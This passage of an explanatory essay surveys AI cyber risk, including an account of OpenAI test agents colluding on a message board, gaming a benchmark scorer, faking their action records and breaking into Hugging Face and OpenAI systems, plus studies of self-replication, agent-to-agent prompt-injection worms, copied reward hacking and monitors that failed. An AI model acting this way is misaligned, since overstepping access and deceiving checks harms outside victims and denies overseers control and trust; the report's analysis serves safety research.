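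A government might want such a program to threaten another country's electricity, fuel and water. It could also set the program to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal especially to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could also lead governments to skip tests, as Scharre warned about military AI in general.

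A military drone that goes out of control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. A program that had copied itself to computers around the world would have no such limit, and defenders would have to find every copy. The order to deploy the program might be the last human decision, and even that order would be unnecessary if the program escaped during development.

Suppose ten governments each had a 5% chance of deploying such a program within a decade. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. But one government's program would give its rivals a reason to build their own, so several governments might deploy them at around the same time.

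Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to survive in unfamiliar networks by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya. These two simple self-spreading programs did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to what it found. They show that a simple program can do enormous damage, but not that a large AI model, which needs far more computing power, could run unnoticed on other people's machines. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections between scattered computers would be a problem, but they expect engineers to solve it within a few years.

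When they wrote, there was no public evidence that any country had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered the final stage of an attack, in which the program decides for itself how to achieve its goal, the hardest to automate. The espionage campaigns Anthropic has described since then automated much of the work before that stage, but people still chose the targets.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would be enough. A country can't prove what cyberweapons it has without revealing the flaws they exploit, which would make the weapons useless, and software is much easier to leak than uranium. They want governments to keep these weapons away from allied militias and criminal groups, and to fund research on disabling an agent that has escaped. They also recommend that power and water companies keep manual controls, which would be useful whoever launched the attack.

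### Why defenders adopt AI more slowly

Costs, approvals and training delay a hospital's AI defences, but they don't delay a criminal. Even after a supplier fixes a flaw, someone at the hospital may have to test and install the fix.

An attack can be over long before an organisation could approve and buy a defence, so the defence has to be in place beforehand. One ShinyHunters affiliate took only hours to get from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data. In another case, an attacker with a single stolen access token gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

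The at-least-one formula also applies to the hospital's own computers. If it has 200 computers and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 87%, and an attacker may need only one. The hospital can limit the damage by dividing its network into separate parts, so that a break-in at the reception desk doesn't reach the intensive care unit.

AI can also undo a defender's work quickly. When a security product began to detect the Russian group's software, the group's AI agents changed the software until the product no longer detected it. Security companies used to slow attackers down by publishing new detection methods. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around these methods faster than defenders can install them.

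AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model could do in a cyberattack before making the model widely available, so that it can design safeguards before attackers get similar abilities. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for work that could look like an attack, but a small hospital may have no security professional to apply.

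Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, partly because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want schools, hospitals and power companies to have their defences tested with the help of AI. They also propose paying security experts who find flaws in these organisations' systems, as many technology companies already do for their own products.

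Defence, unlike attack, depends on broad adoption. If 1,000 hospitals use the same software and 900 install a fix in the first week, an attacker can use AI to look for the other 100. Suppliers could get fixes in place faster by installing them automatically, just as they speed up AI adoption by switching AI on by default. But few hospitals would want a supplier to change the software on a ventilator without asking, so for some machines a person will have to test the fix first.

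## Can a model do harm before its release?

Even before its release, a model can attack a hospital that never buys an AI product. The developer first trains the model, tests it and often uses it for the company's own work, and at each stage the model may be able to run code and reach other computers.

Much of an agent's training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. Because the model acts during training, it can also do damage then. During testing, the company may switch off safeguards to find the limits of what the model can do. During internal deployment, staff give the model real work and sometimes access to the company's own code.

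Each of these is a gate, because the company could decline to start or decide to stop. Outsiders control none of these gates and often don't know that the model exists. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Internal use can reveal problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which some staff used a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered, so the company paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring access to a limited group. This happened in July 2026, while a much more serious failure was also under way.

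### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

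The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

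ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into with the intended flaw, which is hard to know in advance. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. Instead, they began looking for ways to cheat.

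On 8 July, one of the agents set up a message board that other agents could find. More than 50 joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

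Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their later work aimed to get past this check. For example, they looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain faked entries, all apparently small trials.

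The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents found working login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this was a stronger motive than stealing answers, but it inferred this from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully reveal a model's motives. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

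OpenAI confirmed that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because the attack involved real harm to another company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

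Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack subsided. Hugging Face cut off the agents' remaining access on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers before a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, when the AI its staff use to detect suspicious activity flagged the attack. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. It found no evidence that the attacker had changed the public models or datasets on its platform.

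Hugging Face did not know whose system had hacked it. OpenAI linked the hack to its own test on 20 July and announced this the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing. For most of the incident, Hugging Face couldn't have asked OpenAI to stop the test, because neither company knew that the test was the cause.

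Safeguards also hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests because the material looked like an attack. They ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers instead. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for its agents to measure how well the agents could attack.

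### Did anyone have to adopt AI?

This attack required no decision by any customer, regulator or victim, but people at OpenAI made a series of choices, several of which they could have decided differently.

| What OpenAI did | What another choice might have changed |
| --- | --- |
| Did not act fully on early signs, although a team saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission in late May | Staff could have investigated the behaviour before the July test |
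| Resumed testing after a security incident on 5 July without understanding what the agents had been doing | The test could have waited until they did |
| Included tasks that no model had ever solved | Fewer agents would have had a reason to look for ways to cheat |
| Left out protections that it gives customers | In a later test, these cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 100 times |
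| Ran the test without monitoring the agents' reasoning | Monitors could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in |

The last two rows are based on OpenAI's own estimates. OpenAI made them after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve its monitors, so the estimates may be too favourable. METR's investigation can't show whether they are, because METR agreed with OpenAI to study only how the agents behaved. The investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' earlier communication in training, or their later attack on OpenAI's own network.

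The incident is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders without anyone outside its developer adopting it. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do harm without human decisions, because OpenAI chose to train the model, run the test and give the agents tools. This was a developer-only pathway by the test for gates. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, so the attack faded when their runs ended.

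Customers help pay for such tests through their subscriptions, so a long boycott might eventually leave a developer with less money for research, but it would not have stopped a test in July. Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws in its systems earlier, and its users could have kept their credentials private, but neither is a decision about whether to use AI. However, the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold data about their test, so a business outside the AI industry would have been an unlikely target for this attack.

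The damage was also modest. The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The incident shows that a model can do harm before its release, but to cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do far more harm before someone stopped them.

Other developers have had related failures. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to systems during testing after someone accidentally gave them internet access. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly.

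### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restarted them one by one as it judged them safe. It also locked away the research model's weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run was paused for longer.

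OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the run. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached the internet and used a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

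The failure also undermined OpenAI's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company as admitting that its argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

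OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A new system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, a stop that fast could have ended the run more than two hours sooner. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep separate. Finding such gaps through a deliberate search is better than finding them through another company's security logs, though some gaps may remain after the search.

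OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It sees a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

### Direct harm and weakened safeguards

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm directly. A model could also do harm more slowly, by weakening the safeguards on later models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) separates these two routes. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

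DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at concealment as the most skilled people. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument but doubted that severe harm requires so much skill at concealment.

The paper's best example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The damage involved no concealment and needed only access to a system that sends out updates and a failure of the usual checks. The paper's other example, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty code, falls short of the paper's own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses.

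The Hugging Face incident supports their objection. The agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning and in tens of thousands of messages, and where METR found them planning to fake their records, they aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI missed the attack because it wasn't monitoring that test. DeepMind's argument relied on a comparison with employees under normal oversight, so it is less reassuring about a test that nobody is monitoring.

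CrowdStrike could crash so many computers only because its customers had already installed its software. A model used inside Google could likewise affect people through Android or Chrome. Those people would have chosen a phone or a browser, but not the model that helped write its code. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's safety case covered a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which greatly affects how far a model's mistake could spread.

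The slower route starts when a developer uses a model to help build or run the safeguards for the next one. A misaligned model might sabotage this work. But the reviewers point out that even if the model had no hidden aims, safeguards could decay because staff relied on AI too much and stopped checking it.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions, and a model's careless changes to the monitor's code reduce this to 97%. If the next model attempts 100 such actions, and the monitor catches or misses each one independently, the chance that it misses at least one rises from 63% to 95%. Nothing would have gone wrong when the first model changed the code, so staff would have little reason to check that code again.

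The reviewers identified this route by reasoning about what could happen, and they give no case in which it led to serious harm. METR's investigation shows how the reliance could develop. Three people could not read nearly all the transcripts, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When METR asked for a second analysis, Sol suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming. METR saw no evidence that Sol was lying but could not rule it out.

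OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Developers may have no alternative if agents act too fast and write too much for people to follow. The remaining human control is the company's decision about how much of that work a person will check.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer's decision to use AI for AI research is an adoption decision, but it affects many more people than an insurer's decision to automate its claims office. If the research goes faster, attackers may get more capable models sooner, leaving hospitals less time to prepare for attacks. One developer can cause this even if no other company uses AI for research, so this too is a developer-only pathway.

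How much AI speeds up research depends on the work it can't do. Let *s* be the share of a project that AI speeds up, and *k* how many times faster that share becomes. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of that work ten times as fast. That part now takes eight days and the rest still takes 20, so the project finishes in 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. People might spend those days deciding which question to study or whether a surprising result is real.

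The best outside evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. But outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, because the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

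Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet through either an observed or an expected speed-up. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR is more willing to conclude that AI has already accelerated progress, and it thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated this.

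Sceptics doubt that this progress extends to research without a clear right answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. METR's estimate for Anthropic does not refute them, because it covers well-specified tasks. In terms of the formula, their argument is that *s* may stay well below 1 however large *k* becomes.

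METR's experience at OpenAI gives some support to this view. Investigating an incident is open-ended work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it poorly. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

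Yet METR also concluded that without AI, people could not have done the investigation in the time available. An unreliable assistant can still speed up research if people catch enough of its mistakes. The test also covered only one model and one unusually confusing job, and METR thought better instructions could have prevented some of the problems.

The agents' progress on their own project was similarly uneven. They took only hours to work out how to generate the flags, a problem whose answer they could verify, but then spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. This is only weak evidence of bad judgement, because the paper they had read gave them good reason to expect the check, and submitting an answer to find out would have ended an agent's run.

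AI has therefore probably sped up research at one leading company, but there is much less evidence that it can take over the open-ended parts. A developer worried about this could slow down, as OpenAI did for other reasons in August and September. OpenAI said the cost and the delay to its research were great, and a competitor that didn't slow down would have progressed relative to OpenAI.

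## Can AI systems spread by themselves?

The attack on Hugging Face faded when the agents' runs ended, but it could have continued if the agents had first copied themselves to machines that OpenAI did not control. Programs that spread by themselves, called *worms*, have existed for decades, but AI adds new things that could spread this way.

A model could copy its *weights* (its parameters) to another computer and start running there. An attacker's *instructions* could pass from one agent to the next without changing the model each agent uses. Agents could also copy *behaviour*, such as cheating, from other agents' work, even if nobody wanted it to spread.

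| What spreads | What has to be in place already | How far it spread in a 2026 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A computer with a security flaw and hardware that can run the model | From one server to three more, one after another |
| Instructions | An agent that reads messages from others and can act on them | Through up to five agents in a row |
| Behaviour | Agents that can see one another's work | To 30% of the agents in networks of 256 |

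### Copying a model's weights

*RepliBench*, a 2025 test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers four abilities a model would need to copy itself: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, but they failed an identity check like those that banks use and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

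AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that the best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI still considered success in the real world unlikely, because a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

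Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). It told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The server hosted a website with a security flaw, which the agent had to find for itself. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a test message.

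Some of the agents ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them copy Qwen's instead.

| Model running the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
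| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

The refusals are weak protection. Whether the Qwen models refused depended on how Palisade described the task, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

For several models, breaking into a server was easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but only six of those runs (16%) ended with a working copy. Its successor, released three months later, reached 81%. The smaller Qwen model also did better than the larger one, even though it needs only one data-centre processor and the larger one needs two.

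Palisade then tested whether a copy could make further copies. It set up four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second server, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy to the fourth. Each break-in exploited a different kind of flaw. The process took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and Palisade then ended the experiment.

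That chain proves that a copy can make further copies, but we can't tell from it how often this would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the single-server test, only about one chain in 27 would get that far. In a separate test with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

### How realistic was the experiment?

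Palisade made its servers much easier to attack than most real ones. It planted one simple flaw in each, and breaking in revealed login details that real websites rarely store there. The servers had no firewall and nobody was monitoring them. Palisade also gave the agent the server's name, so it didn't have to search the internet for a target.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding suitable targets. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the open internet have. To spread, a program would need to find a machine with both this hardware and a flaw it could exploit.

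Security experts disagree about how worrying the result is. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks we are quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

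O'Reilly's objection is strong for a well-run company, where staff might notice an intruder moving 119 gigabytes, but weaker for organisations that move large models every day, where one more transfer might not stand out. One round of copying took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically took ten days to detect a break-in, according to a 2024 finding cited by Air and colleagues.

A later AISI test weakens the objection about planted flaws. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had reviewed the network's design for security and had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

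AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the network had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also involved only breaking in, not copying a model. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, so to copy itself it would first have to get its weights out of OpenAI's systems. But AISI found in 2026 that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap lasts, people could download models with Astra's hacking skills in 2027.

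### Smaller models on household devices

A worm could spread beyond servers with powerful processors if a small enough model could do the work. Zhou and Freeman tested this at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

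Running on a device is only one step in spreading. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the other steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach this level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and that small self-copying models could follow soon after.

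This is a forecast based on a trend, and the tests were easier than real conditions. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Spread would also be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days rather than hours. But if the number doubled every three days, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month.

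Ordinary worms already infect household devices, but programmers usually have to prepare them for each type of device. Zhou and Freeman worry that a model could work out how to use a device it had never encountered. Shutting down one data centre would not stop a model that spread this way, and most people don't check household devices such as ovens for unfamiliar software.

### Would a model copy itself without orders?

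Palisade told its agents to copy a model, so it tested whether they could do so, not whether they were inclined to. A person could give agents the same instruction. Renting a server that can run one of the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and all the software Palisade used with those models is public. If a criminal started such a program, the harm would begin through the single-actor pathway and continue through the self-spreading one, as with the military agents that Dubber and Lazar fear.

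It is less clear whether a model would start copying itself against its developer's wishes. In the December 2025 report, AISI found no evidence that models had tried this spontaneously, although their ability to do so had improved greatly.

Other researchers have induced models to try to copy themselves by putting them in unusual situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, versus 0.5% in a comparison group. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were put under work pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. These results suggest that whether a model tries to copy itself depends heavily on the situation, so the behavior is hard to rule out by testing only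 a few.

Models have more often attacked outsiders to complete a task. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges and found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to the passages of AISI's report that Willison quotes, some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but none succeeded and AISI knows of no harm. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

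In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a *supply-chain attack*, meaning tampering with software that other people will install. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contacted the person who runs an open-source project. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with a real person.

AISI then studied this tendency in simulations, where an AI model simulated the outside world and no agent could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's public release. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and turned off the filters that would normally block attacks. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. For example, it invented identities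 and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Constantin (2026) gives the overall rate in the title of *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

The July incident and the simulations are evidence that models sometimes attack outsiders to complete a task, which is different from wanting to survive or multiply. Neither showed a model trying to copy itself. But a supply-chain attack can reach every computer that installs the altered software. A model willing to carry out such an attack for a test score might also copy itself if more copies would help it finish a job.

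Training could strengthen the inclination, because companies are training models to do longer and longer tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down. Air and colleagues cite theoretical work that predicts such training will produce a drive for self-preservation. So far, the evidence that AI can copy itself is much stronger than the evidence that it would choose to.

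### Instructions that pass between agents

Instructions can spread among AI agents even if no agent is trying to spread them. An agent that reads messages from strangers may mistake one for an order from its owner, and the order may be to pass the message on.

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, an early example of a message that makes AI email assistants send it to other assistants. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues argue that Morris II worked only in a small, simplified system and never gained lasting control of an assistant. They tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an AI agent on one's own computer. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, and its agents can run commands, manage files and exchange messages on more than 50 platforms, including some where they interact with other people's agents.

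The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. A single message was enough to infect an agent, which then kept the attacker's instructions, acted on them and passed them to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five different AI models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when the attack came through the add-ons that users install to give their agents new skills. Some models were good at blocking other versions of the attack, but none reliably blocked the add-on version.

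The instructions passed through up to five agents in a row. Chains usually ended because the models reworded the text as they passed it on, until it no longer worked. A shared link or add-on doesn't have this limit, because it stays the same however many agents pass it on.

Unlike a copy of Qwen, an AgentWorm attacker doesn't have to find powerful processors, because the victims have already set up their agents to use a model. The attacker also doesn't need to steal weights or break into a computer in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with a second program, Hermes Agent, so the weakness is not just a mistake in OpenClaw's code. Both programs give an agent wide powers and let it read text from people its owner doesn't know.

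OpenClaw already includes a setting that completely stopped the attack by running the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can change on the computer. But Zhang and colleagues examined settings that users had made public and found that none of those users had turned on the controls that would stop the infection from spreading. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but if even they leave the controls off, others probably do too.

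Some people may leave the sandbox off because they install these agents to work with their files and accounts. Others may never have looked at the setting. Either way, a user who thought only about their own benefit would overlook part of the risk, because an infected agent also endangers everyone whose agents it communicates with.

### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how bad behaviour spreads among agents without an attacker, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and would reject a correct solution. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could break its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

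When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

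In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed, since they copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. They may also have learned how to cheat from any working example, since most still copied a cheat marked as rejected.

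To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

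When honest agents warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, only 12% of agents were cheating after the same three rounds. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Habits were also easier to remove than copied weights would be. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A company could therefore remove much of this behaviour by starting again with new agents, whereas a copy of a model on a stranger's server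 would keep running.

The results come from one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that agents copy cheating in this setting, but weaker evidence that agents would copy something more serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were planning together on a message board, so imitation was probably not the only reason so many joined in.

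The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another.

### When does spread keep going?

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. Epidemiologists use the same idea to predict whether a disease will spread. For a model that copies its weights, the average is:

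R = n × q × s

Here *n* is the number of machines each copy tries, *q* is the share of those machines that are suitable, and *s* is the success rate on suitable machines. A machine is suitable if it has the right hardware and a flaw the model can exploit. The spread dies out if R is below 1, and the number of copies tends to grow if R is above 1.

Palisade's result for Qwen3.6-27B gives an *s* of 0.33. The experiment did not measure *n* or *q*, so this table uses invented values for them. It assumes that each copy tries 100 machines.

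| Share of machines that are suitable (q) | New copies per copy (R) | Average number of copies in the tenth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.33 | Almost none |
| 2.5% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 1.65 | About 150 |
| 10% | 3.3 | About 153,000 |

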